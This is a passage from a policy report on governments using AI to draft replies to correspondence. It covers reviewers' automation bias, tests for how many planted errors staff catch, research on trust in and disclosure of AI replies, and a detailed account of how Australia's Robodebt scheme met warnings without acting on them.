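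These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot has to be to do more good than harm. If *p* is the share of its suggestions that are correct, it helps across all 35 questions when 35*p* is greater than 18(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 34%. On easy questions, a correct suggestion adds only about 10 points and a wrong one takes away about 50, so the chatbot has to be right about 83% of the time. Only four of the questions were easy, so the second figure could be well off. But the reason for the gap is general, because people who already know the answer, such as an experienced official answering a routine letter, have little to gain from a suggestion and a lot to lose.

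The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and how accurate it actually was was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in how often they agreed with good and bad chatbots. They also rejected good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. However, the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, and an official who can consult the rules should do better.

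A trial in Colorado shows why a department can't simply ask its staff whether a tool works. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with eight officials who decide unemployment claims and often have to send follow-up questions to the claimant or the employer. The officials alternated weekly between writing the questions alone and editing AI drafts. Reviewers from the state's quality team then compared the sets of questions without knowing how each had been produced.

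All eight officials found the Colorado tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But average drafting time fell by only four seconds, and reviewers saw no clear difference in quality. On complex cases, editing took as much time as the tool saved. The tool did seem to help two officials, who had written weaker questions without it and said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Japan's survey asked officials whether they wanted to use the drafting app, and by that standard the Colorado tool would have been a clear success.

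### Green's case against relying on review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, policies and other documents that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that such rules can do more harm than good. Governments adopt tools they know to be imperfect on the condition that a person oversees them, which people can't reliably do. The condition still makes the tools look safe, so officials and the public examine them less closely. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch it.

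Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief, who chose the system, and the vendors, who supplied it, were more responsible than the detective.

A lot of evidence supports the premise that people can't do the job of checking machine output. The doctors in Biro's study missed most of the planted errors, and the caseworkers in Gosciak's often followed bad suggestions. Green also cites evidence that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and that explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong.

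But Green himself mentions at least one good counterexample. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when they decide which reports of neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found, as Green reports, that they overrode many of the wrong scores. A likely reason is that they also had the report itself, which gave them grounds to doubt the score.

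Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check on the day they are made. An official can check a drafted reply against the letter, so his premise is weaker for correspondence. It is only somewhat weaker, though, because Biro's doctors also had the patients' messages in front of them and still missed errors. A fairer premise is that people often fail at review and that nobody can assume they succeed without measuring it.

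Green's next premise is that a promise of review makes a tool look safe, which fits the Department for Education's low rating for the risk of over-reliance. Whether this does harm depends on what the tool replaces. The caseworkers in Gosciak's study were wrong half the time without a chatbot, and the raters in Fu's study much preferred GPT-3 to a form letter. A flawed tool with weak review can still be an improvement, which is consistent with Green's argument.

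His point about blame, like Elish's, applies less strongly to letters, since few wrongly answered letters cause a scandal. But a department that can answer every question about accuracy by pointing to its staff has little reason to find out how accurate the tool is.

Green would require an agency to publish evidence that a tool improves decisions and that the proposed oversight works, and then win public approval before using it. For correspondence, requiring evidence is reasonable and fairly easy to do. Formal approval seems excessive for software that drafts replies about school admissions, but is easier to justify for software that helps decide which emails get no reply.

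### What a reviewer needs

Automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A department can change all three, so the poor results above are not inevitable.

Reviewers need enough time. In an experiment with pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure moved their judgements closer to the AI's advice. Fu's volunteers took almost three minutes for each reply, even though the emails were short and they had no briefing packs to consult. The Department for Education expects its officials to take about one minute. Careful reading may also use up most of the time that drafting saves. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a hospital where clinicians wrote faster with drafts but took longer to read before they acted, so the total time barely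 changed. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a message elsewhere. A plan to halve drafting time probably relies on officials checking less, even if the department doesn't intend that.

They also need the full letter, preferably before they see the draft. The most dangerous drafts in Boston were wrong about urgency, which a reader can judge only from what the patient wrote. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better when they had to make a preliminary decision first. An official could read the letter and write one line on what the person wants, such as "missed the appeal deadline, was in hospital", before the software shows a draft. That would take perhaps 20 seconds and make it hard to approve a reply that never mentions the hospital.

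Knowledge of the subject helps, though seniority is a poor measure of it. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but years of experience made little difference among Gosciak's caseworkers, who had to cover many different benefits. People's own assessment of their knowledge may be an even worse measure. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who considered themselves familiar with a topic were less accurate when a chatbot gave them a wrong answer. It would be safer to send each draft, with the source documents attached, to someone who works on the policy it covers.

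A reviewer who spots a problem must also be free to act on it. The New York clinicians could ignore a draft and write their own reply, but a junior official who may only use standard lines can't. If no approved line covers the father's missed deadline, the official needs permission to write a new sentence or to pass the letter to someone who has that permission. Permission is not enough, though, because people often use it badly. Green describes American judges who overrode recommendations to release defendants, and did so more harshly for Black defendants than for white ones with the same risk score.

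People who check drafts have to find out when they were wrong to learn which ones to override. Practice alone doesn't seem to teach this, since the caseworkers in Gosciak's test agreed with the chatbot about as often at the end as at the beginning. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research that people examine a decision more thoroughly when they feel accountable for it, and suggests putting them in direct contact with those it affects. For letters, a simple way to give officials both feedback and direct contact would be to send any follow-up from the writer to the official who approved the first reply. But many people who get a poor answer never write again, so the department also has to look for unreported errors.

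### How to run a seeded-error test

A department can measure its catch rate by planting known errors in its staff's ordinary work. The Department for Education, for example, could take a set of old emails, change the names and other personal details, and have two policy experts agree on what a good reply to each must contain. It would then prepare a sound draft for each email and a second version with one error in it. The errors should be of the kinds that do most harm:

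- a standard line that is out of date
- an account of the ordinary appeal process that ignores the father's stay in hospital
- a refusal in such warm language that the reader could miss it
- an invented fact or date

For a triage tool, the equivalent is an email that needs an answer, such as the one about the brother in a foreign jail, but is labeled "No Response Required".

The software would randomly show some officials the sound draft and others the faulty one, as Gosciak and colleagues did with their suggestions. A third group should get the email with no draft, so the department can see how many mistakes people make unaided. Varying the email writer's name and spelling would show whether reviewers are less careful with some people than with others.

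Staff should know that the department runs such tests, but not which emails are part of one. The system has to stop these replies from being sent. Senior colleagues would then judge the final text without knowing who wrote it or whether it began as a faulty draft, much as Colorado's quality team did. They should count an error as caught only if the reply corrects it, since the doctors in Biro's study made many edits that left the error in place. They should also count the sound drafts that officials made worse.

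A small test would be too imprecise to be of much use. If officials caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 39% and 78%. If they caught 120 of 200, the range would narrow to between 53% and 67%, or somewhat wider if only a few officials did all the reviewing. Adding 20 test emails a month to the expected 800 replies would produce 200 results in ten months.

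The department would also need the tool's error rate, which it could estimate by having experts read a random sample of unedited drafts. Suppose 10% of the 800 drafts contain a serious error. If officials caught 60% of these, 32 faulty replies a month would reach the public. If they did no better than Biro's doctors, the number would be between 52 and 60.

The measured rate will probably overstate how well the office normally performs, because people who know about a test take more care. In Colorado, reviewers compared questions that officials wrote without AI during the trial with those the state had sent in the original cases. They preferred the trial versions 56% of the time and the originals 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, been under less pressure or tried harder because they were in a study. This effect should be smaller in a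 test that runs in the background for months than in a one-day workshop. Managers would also have to avoid using the test to discipline individuals, or staff will put their effort into recognising the test emails.

The department should break down the results by type of error. An overall catch rate of 60% could mean that officials catch 90% of wrong dates but only 30% of replies that miss the point, and these problems need different remedies. Wrong dates are a reason to fix the briefing pack. If officials keep approving replies that miss the point, the department could have them write replies to people with unusual circumstances from scratch. It should decide before the test what catch rate would lead it to make that change, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept any number.

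## What staff and correspondents report about AI replies

Most research on AI-drafted replies is based, in some way, on asking people what they think of the replies. A department can do the same even if it doesn't test its reviewers. Readers can judge whether a reply is clear, polite and relevant, but they can't tell from it who read the original letter, and they often can't tell whether the reply's facts are right.

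### Trust in legislators' replies

*Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?* (Kreps and Jakesch, 2023) reports two experiments on how constituents react to letters written wholly or partly by GPT-3. In the first, each participant saw four replies to a constituent's message, according to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023). A person had written one with GPT-3's help, GPT-3 had generated another under close human oversight, and GPT-3 had written a third alone. The fourth was either an ordinary reply by a person or the boilerplate that busy offices send. Only some participants were told which replies involved AI. Participants then said how far they agreed that "the legislator can be trusted".

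Boilerplate replies earned little trust, so they are a low bar for comparison. All three kinds of AI reply earned more, especially those with human involvement. The GovLab concluded that generative AI increases constituents' trust, but Kreps and Jakesch wrote only that AI letters with human oversight may increase it compared with generic automatic responses.

Fu and colleagues, whose team included both Kreps and Jakesch, ran a follow-up study on helpfulness. In its ratings, a reply that someone wrote alone achieved about three-quarters of the gain over boilerplate that an edited GPT-3 draft did, so most of the improvement came from having anyone answer the email and the rest from AI. The study seems to have used the same design as Kreps and Jakesch's earlier one, so the two papers may share participants and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

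That still favours AI if the realistic alternative is boilerplate or silence, as it often is. When an academic emailed British MPs short policy questions, only 46% sent a substantive response, according to PoliticsHome.

Kreps and Jakesch's second experiment compared relevant AI replies with irrelevant ones, which GPT-3 produced fairly often. They found that poor drafts may damage confidence in the legislator. Current models seldom go off topic so obviously and are more likely to produce a fluent reply that misses one important fact. A participant reading someone else's correspondence could easily miss that fact too.

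### What trust leaves out

Participants trusted the legislator more after replies that GPT-3 wrote alone than after boilerplate, even though no person had to read the constituent's message. Trust can therefore rise while nobody reads what constituents write. The GovLab, though enthusiastic, recognised this and asked whether politicians who answer faster will be more willing to listen.

*Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) has a similar limit. In that experiment, 220 citizens each rated six government replies on how much each reply contributed to trust. GPT-4o had made some of the replies more polite, empathetic and clear. Because the model rewrote existing replies, a higher rating would mean that the wording had improved, which a department could achieve without reopening any cases.

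A study would have to follow real letters to find out whether anyone took in what they said. A department could randomly assign incoming letters either to officials who write replies from scratch or to officials who edit AI drafts. The next day, researchers would ask each official what the person wanted and whether anything about the case was unusual. An official who had read the letter from the woman whose benefit stopped should remember that she disputed the decision. Three months later, the researchers would check whether the department had looked at her file and corrected any mistake, and whether she had needed to write again or go to her MP. They would also check whether similar complaints had reached somebody who could change the policy.

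Such a study would be large but feasible. If 20% of people write again after a reply that an official wrote alone, and 25% after an AI-drafted one, a department would need about 1,100 letters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Department for Education's correspondence team, with about 1,000 queries a month, could collect them in a little over two months.

### Whether to tell people

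Half of the participants in Fu's follow-up saw the AI replies with a label saying that an AI communication tool had generated "elements" of them. On the study's scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the score of edited drafts from 0.69 to 0.65, which could be chance, and that of GPT-3's unedited replies from 0.62 to 0.56, which probably isn't. Fu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the second drop, but their test statistic (2.67) implies about 0.008. Even with the label, edited drafts scored higher than replies people wrote alone.

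Other researchers have found a larger penalty. Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently placed less trust in someone who disclosed using AI. According to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025), students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust still fell when the disclosure added that a human had reviewed the output, which is a problem for departments because they would most naturally use this label.

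In a later experiment, reported in Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), 94 people read a notice in which a warehouse's managing director dismissed a worker. Those who learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT gave him an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 from those who didn't. With so few participants, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.82. People who saw the disclosure also rated the director as less committed and less authentic, and his working practices as less typical. Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to shrink as AI use becomes routine. A letter refusing someone a benefit might provoke a similar reaction, though correspondents have a longer relationship with a department than the participants had with a fictional director.

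Not every experiment finds a penalty for using AI. For *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (2025), Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues had 1,637 people play games in which one player wrote a message to win another's trust. Predictive text made little difference to trust, whether or not the writer disclosed it. This may not hold for government replies, because a player in a one-off game has less reason to care about the writer's effort than a woman who has lost her income.

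In *The disclosure dilemma*, Long (2025) tested how 1,500 people responded to public health messages when they learned from the start, or only afterwards, that AI had generated them. People who knew from the start found the message less credible and retained 17% less of its information, but they thought no worse of the institution. Those who found out afterwards thought the source much less trustworthy and less transparent. Without a disclosure, people did not suspect that AI had written these professional-quality messages.

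If a department labels its AI-drafted replies, some readers will trust them less and may remember less of their content, which matters if a letter contains an appeal deadline. If it doesn't label them, few readers will notice that AI wrote the drafts until somebody exposes the practice, and Schilke told Ober that exposure by a third party is the worst outcome for trust.

People are unlikely to discover that AI drafted a particular letter, but a department can hardly expect to keep a whole drafting system secret. If its letters don't mention the system, correspondents will probably learn about it from the press. British departments have to publish records of such tools, and journalists read them. Schools Week has reported on the Department for Education's tool, and Sir Julian Lewis found out about the Treasury's software by reading about it.

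In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann concluded that being upfront about AI use may be the better policy. I think a stronger argument for disclosure would hold even if it always reduced trust. The father who missed the appeal deadline because he was in hospital needs to know that a model drafted his reply, so that he has a reason to check whether it dealt with the hospital stay and to ask for someone to look again. Trusting the letter less may be good for him if he reads it more critically.

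A vague notice that "AI may have assisted" gives the correspondent nothing to act on. The letter could instead name the official who read the email and include that official's contact details. This fits Schilke and Reimann's suggestion that people who disclose AI use should show effort and human ownership. A department should use such a label only if the official has read the email, and should test it before relying on it.

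### What the polls asked

Polls on AI in politics seldom ask about letters, so they are easy to misread. *Constituent Engagement Survey Results* (Moses, Neblo and Minozzi, 2025) reports a survey of 1,001 American adults from an online panel, with answers weighted to match the population. A random half of the sample, 508 people, rated several ways for members of Congress "to hear from people like you". About 21% thought an AI chatbot on a member's website would be effective, and 44% thought it would be ineffective. In comparison, 68% thought in-person town halls would be effective. When asked about their own use, 31% said they were likely to use a chatbot.

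The question's wording makes these figures less precise than they look. In the same list, 42% rated email newsletters as an effective way for members to hear from people, but newsletters only carry information from members to people, so some respondents must have been rating how much they liked each channel. A chatbot also differs from an AI-drafted reply because the user knows it is a machine and no legislator signs its replies. Someone who dislikes chatbots might accept a drafted letter, or might object to it more because of the signature.

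In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Neblo (2025) presented these results to Congress and argued that AI should be "a subsidy for human attention, not a substitute". He would have offices use AI to help with routine requests and spend the time saved talking with constituents. He has spent years designing online town halls, so he has an interest in offices using the time that way. But he is right that the value of the time saved depends on how an office uses it.

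The British evidence has even less to do with letters. Claudia Davey, a former MP's aide, writes in *The Slop Gap* (2026), an essay published by ThinkLabour, that almost half of respondents to a Brunel University poll did not support MPs using AI "in any capacity". Brunel's published survey, *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025), is narrower. It asked 990 people in the UK about AI helping MPs make better decisions, and about AI or robots making decisions instead of MPs. Support was higher for the first, and 80% opposed the second, according to Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*. Neither question covers a caseworker using AI to draft a routine letter.

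Pickering and colleagues also cite a British experiment by Horvath and others, which found that people were more willing to accept AI in public services when the system was accurate and transparent and had an accessible way to appeal. The Foreign Office, which wrote "N/A" under appeals in its triage record, could act on that finding without another poll.

### How much incoming mail AI writes

In a 2026 survey of MPs' staff, 64% of respondents had difficulty meeting the demands of the job in the time expected, and 50.9% were in psychological distress, the highest level the survey has recorded, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs*. The 627 respondents were fewer than one in five of the more than 3,500 staff MPs employ, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond.

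It is less clear how much of this pressure comes from AI. Estelle Warhurst, who helps run the staff group behind the survey, told PoliticsHome that more people turn to MPs because advice centres have lost funding. Staff also face problems that a drafting tool would do little about. Two-thirds of respondents had taken calls from suicidal members of the public, and 78% had received threats.

Claudia Davey blames AI for the growth in email. She reports that staff in the survey estimated from memory that email had doubled in a year, and that one staffer's impression was that half of the emails to their office contained AI text. People are poor at recognising AI text. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman found that people could not identify AI-written profiles for jobs, dating and holiday lets. Staff who read hundreds of emails a week may do better, but the true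 share could be well above or below half.

Public bodies report something similar, also mostly without counts. ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) says practitioners have told the regulator that AI-written freedom of information requests are growing in number and complexity. ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* says only that AI "may explain" the rise in requests in 2025. Lawyers writing in Local Government Lawyer also suspect a link, but call the proportion of AI-written requests uncertain. Ben Worthy, an academic at Birkbeck who surveyed councils' information officers in 2025 and 2026, told Parliament that the use of AI was relatively low but still added to the strain.

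Even a small share of AI-written messages can cause a lot of work. Practitioners told the ICO that AI-written requests can be very long and repetitive, and that it can be hard to identify what the person wants. Some misquote the law. HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints* reports that health service complaints teams have received AI-written letters running to dozens of pages, with invented information. If the person then uses AI to answer the reply, the public body gets another long email.

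The best available count of letters from MPs and peers to the government shows no surge since AI became popular. They sent more in 2025 than in 2024, but far fewer than in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The count omits emails to MPs themselves, where the increase may be largest, and doesn't measure how difficult the letters are to answer. In February 2026 a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions blamed delays on more enquiries from MPs and more complex cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The department's response included extra staff and a single telephone number for MPs.

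### Are AI replies the only affordable answer?

Claudia Davey thinks MPs have three options. They can hire more staff, but staffing budgets have already risen by more than 68% since 2018, and voters dislike anything that looks like higher expenses. They can tell constituents to expect slower answers, but her old office did that for campaign emails and people complained. The third option is AI, which she would have MPs use to answer mass campaigns so that human effort goes where people need it most.

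This proposal is reasonable for campaign emails, where the sender may have spent less than a minute and the office only needs to state the MP's position. Her strongest point is the growth in email, because no plausible number of new staff could keep up if it really doubled every year.

But she shows that the other options are unpopular, not that they are unaffordable. PoliticsHome's *There is a hidden crisis inside MPs’ offices* puts the public cost of MPs' staff at about £200 million a year, or roughly £57,000 per staff member. At that rate, one more caseworker for each of the 650 MPs would cost about £37 million a year. Parliament could choose not to spend that much.

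Her own experience also suggests that software that groups emails would save more time than software that writes replies. Her office already sent bulk responses to campaigns, but answering everyone still took hours. Westminster Brief's *Technology* reports that Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, complained in the Commons that Microsoft Copilot offers to write emails to her constituents, which she doesn't want, but won't help her manage an inbox full of lobbyists' spam and bots.

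However, sorting becomes harder as AI-written mail grows. Suppose an office gets 1,000 emails a month, and 100 of them are personal messages that staff need to act on. Its software flags 90 of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900, which is another 90, so half of the flagged emails need action. If 1,000 AI-written campaign emails are added and the error rates stay the same, the software still flags 90 personal messages but wrongly flags 190 other emails. Fewer than a third of the flagged emails then need action, and staff have to read 280 emails instead of 180 to find the same 90 messages.

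AI also makes campaign emails harder to recognize by their identical wording, because it can write a different text for every sender. Researchers who emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators found that response rates to messages by GPT-3 and by people differed by only 2%, according to Brookings. McCabe, in an essay on AI-written mail, argues that the legislators who take letters most seriously suffer most, since they may spend hours debating a chatbot. If they protect themselves by having AI reply, the two machines can go on answering each other indefinitely at almost no cost. An office could then report thousands of prompt replies while personal letters still wait for an answer.

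Filtering out everything that looks AI-written would be a mistake, because some of it is personal. A woman whose benefit has stopped might ask a chatbot to write to her MP because she finds official letters difficult. The chatbot might produce four pages that misquote a regulation and mention only on page three that she can't pay her rent. That letter needs a patient reader more than a well-written letter does. An office that discourages such letters would shut out people who had never managed to write before, and even Claudia Davey counts helping them write as a benefit of AI.

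A fourth option is to reduce the number of people who need to write. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* recommends learning from complaints collectively, with better statistics and an ombudsman who can pursue both individual and shared fixes. The charity's website WhatDoTheyKnow already publishes information requests with their answers, so the next person may not have to ask. If fifty people write because the same rule stopped their benefits, correcting the rule helps all of them, as well as anyone else affected who never wrote.

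## The Robodebt inquiry: how warnings were answered without being heard

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government demanded money from welfare recipients based on a calculation that was often wrong. Recipients, staff, charities, lawyers and members of parliament, far more than fifty in all, pointed this out. Many of them got a reply, but the government kept using the calculation. In 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, an inquiry with the power to compel evidence, which obtained many of the emails and drafts behind those replies.

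The Robodebt scheme shows in unusual detail how a department can handle a warning it would rather not act on, and drafting software would not have changed that department's motives. The scheme used no language models. Its software followed a simple rule, and people wrote the replies that defended it, so it can't show how AI affects such replies.

### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office received only annual figures from employers. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of six people involved, the Department of Human Services used software that divided a person's annual pay by 26 and treated the result as their pay for every fortnight. If this average was higher than what the person had reported, the department invited them to prove that they had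 not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they failed to.

Suppose a student works from July to December, earns A$1,000 a fortnight and claims no benefits. From January to June he studies, earns nothing, reports this correctly and receives a benefit. His annual pay is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight, so the software calculates that he left A$500 unreported in each of the 13 fortnights when he was on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the department will claim it overpaid him by A$200 a fortnight and demand A$2,600. He owes nothing, but to prove it he needs payslips from a job he may have left years ago, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year.

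According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Royal Commission's 2023 report, officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. In 2014 Human Services found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those its staff calculated by hand. The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that such debts might not be consistent with that law. Human Services then removed the word "averaging" from its proposal but kept the method. A cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015.

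In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese, the prime minister who received the Commission's report, put the number of victims at more than 500,000. The government had expected the scheme to save A$4.77 billion. It saved about A$406 million and spent about A$971 million running the scheme and winding it up, a net loss of A$565 million.

### Recipients, staff and charities

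The first warning came in 2015, when Human Services tried the scheme on 2,600 people and about 60% did not respond to its attempts to contact them, far more than it had assumed. Officials drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, but a manager stopped it before it reached her. People might not have responded because they had moved, were ill or didn't understand the letter, but the scheme treated them all as having failed to disprove a debt. A correspondence unit would make a similar mistake if it assumed that everyone who never wrote again was satisfied.

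Those who did respond often couldn't follow the process, which the Commission called impenetrable at times. The Ombudsman found in 2017 that Human Services had not clearly explained parts of the system to recipients or to its own staff. The student can't easily work out which payslips would disprove the A$500 figure if he doesn't know it is an average.

Staff noticed the fault early because they handled the cases. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 that the process did not collect the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. She then went to her managers, and on 25 January 2017 she emailed Campbell. That day Campbell sent staff an email about misrepresentations in the media, assuring them that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The Commission found that the assurance was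 false and did not address the concerns.

The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 had already promised "no change" to how the department assessed income or calculated overpayments, and the Commission found that this wording helped to hide the use of averaging. Nearly two years later, the head of the department gave the same assurance to employees who could see from their own cases that it was wrong.

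The public servants' union had written to Campbell six days before Taylor did, reporting that the department was issuing debts without proof that they existed. Neither the union nor the Commission had evidence of any response, according to a passage of the Commission's report reprinted by the blog North Coast Voices.

Cassandra Goldie, head of the Australian Council of Social Service, a national welfare charity, raised practical problems with the scheme and two fundamental ones: the averaging and the requirement that people disprove their debts. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, acted on some of the practical problems and replied about those, but did nothing about the two fundamental ones. His reply might still have passed as substantive under the British Cabinet Office's definition, which lets a department leave some points out. Software that checked drafts by counting the points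 they covered could also accept such a reply, because it would give the most important point no more weight than the others.

Members of parliament passed on warnings too. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, Wilkie (2023) recalled raising the matter with ministers and the Ombudsman as early as 2016, after hearing from many distressed constituents. Human Services was also collecting such cases. The exhibits listed in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 29 − Hearing Block 3, 1 February 2023* (2023) include a "List of Cases from Media, MP and Min Corro" (presumably ministerial correspondence), updated on 9 January 2017. The title doesn't show how officials used the list, but the department could evidently compile complaints without AI.

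### Rulings that corrected one case at a time

Recipients could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for a merits review of their debts. On 8 March 2017, in one such review, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged annual pay could not prove an overpayment. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain. The department's lawyers found no error in his ruling and no grounds for an appeal.

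Human Services did not appeal and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not learn of the ruling and use it. The department did not tell other tribunal members about the ruling, and when some decided cases differently, it cited their disagreement as a reason to continue. The Commission concluded that the department had accepted the adverse rulings as correct but followed them only as far as was convenient.

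Senior officials knew that the scheme's legality was in question. In April and May 2017, an official compiled summaries of the tribunal's Robodebt decisions and sent them to the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino. That July, Campbell received a summary of a conference paper in which Peter Hanks, a leading barrister, argued that the scheme was unlawful. In August 2018 a law firm, Clayton Utz, sent Social Services a draft advice on averaging. Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised, and Human Services was still using averaging more than a year later.

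Complaints about letters lack the force of legal rulings, but a correspondence unit could easily respond to them in the same way. Suppose the father who missed the school appeal deadline complains, and an official writes him a proper reply. If nobody changes the briefing pack, the next parent in hospital will get the same useless draft, even though the complaints figures will show the father's complaint as resolved.

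### An assurance that came back as evidence

The Ombudsman's investigation in early 2017 was one of the best chances to stop the scheme. Social Services had the 2014 legal advice, but its officials did not mention it when they met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. They then asked one of the lawyers who had written it for a second advice, and under pressure she wrote one that supported averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman asked for the legal basis in writing, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, decided to withhold the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman's staff asked again after Human Services gave them a document that mentioned a need to change the law. This time Social Services sent both advices, but falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted its process in the meantime.

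Staff also drafted a letter to the Ombudsman, which Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, signed. It stated that the department was satisfied the scheme was operating in line with legislative requirements. The Commission accepted that Pratt did not know about the 2014 advice and that someone in his position may rely on staff to draft letters. But it held that he should have made inquiries before publicly vouching for the legality of a whole scheme. Ed Davey was in a similar position when he signed the refusal to meet Alan Bates.

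The Ombudsman gave Pratt's assurance substantial weight and printed the letter as an appendix to a report in April 2017. Both departments then cited the report, including Pratt's statement, to defend the scheme. Social Services' claim about itself now seemed to come from an independent investigator. The next minister for human services, Michael Keenan, received a briefing that attributed claims to the Ombudsman that were not in the report. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission wrote in 2026 that the Ombudsman had "determined" in 2017 that the scheme complied with the law, although the Royal Commission had criticised the Ombudsman's office for failing to examine that question.

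This kind of error could get past the safeguards on a modern drafting tool. Retrieval-augmented generation reduces the risk that a model will invent a fact, but a careful department would have the model draw on documents such as an Ombudsman's report. The software would find the passage on legality, the model would quote it correctly, and an official who checked the draft against the source would find that they matched. Someone would discover the problem only by asking where the Ombudsman had got the information.

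Two years later, Human Services influenced another of the Ombudsman's reports. In March 2019 its new head, Renée Leon, told the Ombudsman in a letter her staff had helped draft that the scheme's legal position was "not uncertain". The Ombudsman removed a section on legality from its follow-up report. Later that month, government lawyers sent Leon draft advice that a recipient suing over her debt had good prospects. Leon did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman. The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, after two recipients had sued and the Solicitor-General had advised against the practice.

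### Standard lines for the press and parliament

According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's copy of the summary, Human Services dealt with the press in early 2017 by repeating the same talking points and standard lines. Nobody critically assessed whether the lines were accurate, because those who controlled them wanted to get the criticism "shut down as quickly as possible". An official built a media script from the department's "standard words" and from talking points already sent to the minister. The Commission noted the "metronomic regularity" with which officials said that the department used averaging only as a "last resort". This did not answer the criticism, because trying something else first did not make averaging more accurate or more lawful.

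The New Daily (2023) reported that the Commission found Christian Porter, the minister for social services, had misled the public about the complaint rate and about whether the scheme was fair and lawful. The Commission also thought the scheme would probably have ended if he had promptly asked for legal advice in early 2017.

In 2019 another minister, Stuart Robert, said that 99.2% of the debts were correct. In the passages reprinted by North Coast Voices, one of his explanations was that only 0.8% had been overturned on appeal. The Commission concluded that a figure so low could only be the share changed by the tribunal. The department's own reviews had changed about 16% of debts. Robert's figure also treated every unchallenged debt as correct.

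Tudge's office gave journalists information about recipients who had criticised the scheme. His media adviser told the Commission that fewer people then spoke out, "which was the intention". Tudge said he had wanted to correct the record. The Commission called the disclosures an abuse of his power. They also damaged a source of information, because people who fear publicity may stop reporting errors.

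A Senate committee examined the scheme in 2017, but parliamentary privilege limited how the Commission could use the committee's evidence. The Commission's findings therefore reveal more about how ministers and officials answered the press, charities and the Ombudsman than about how they answered legislators.

### The letter to Jennifer Miller

Rhys Cauzzo, who was 28 and had severe depression and anxiety, took his own life on 26 January 2017. Debt collectors had been pursuing him over alleged overpayments from years earlier. The Commission found that after a newspaper reported his case, Campbell and a deputy, Malisa Golightly, were mainly concerned with distancing his death from the scheme and with "work[ing] on a narrative".

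Tudge ordered an investigation, and his department prepared a letter from him to Cauzzo's mother, Jennifer Miller. The New Daily's *Robodebt failings not his responsibility, Alan Tudge says* (2023) reports that one of Tudge's advisers emailed officials to say his office wanted a line added to the letter stating that Tudge had investigated and was "confident the department has done everything correctly". The exhibits from Tudge's hearing include an email about the letter, headed "Minister has requested brief and redraft", and the brief with the letter that he signed.

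The investigators examined whether staff had followed procedures and treated Cauzzo respectfully, but not whether his debt was accurate or why he had to disprove it. Even within that scope, they failed to notice that staff had not marked his file with a "vulnerability indicator", which could have led to more help. Staff should have added one after September 2015, when, according to the investigation report, Human Services learned that Cauzzo had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts.

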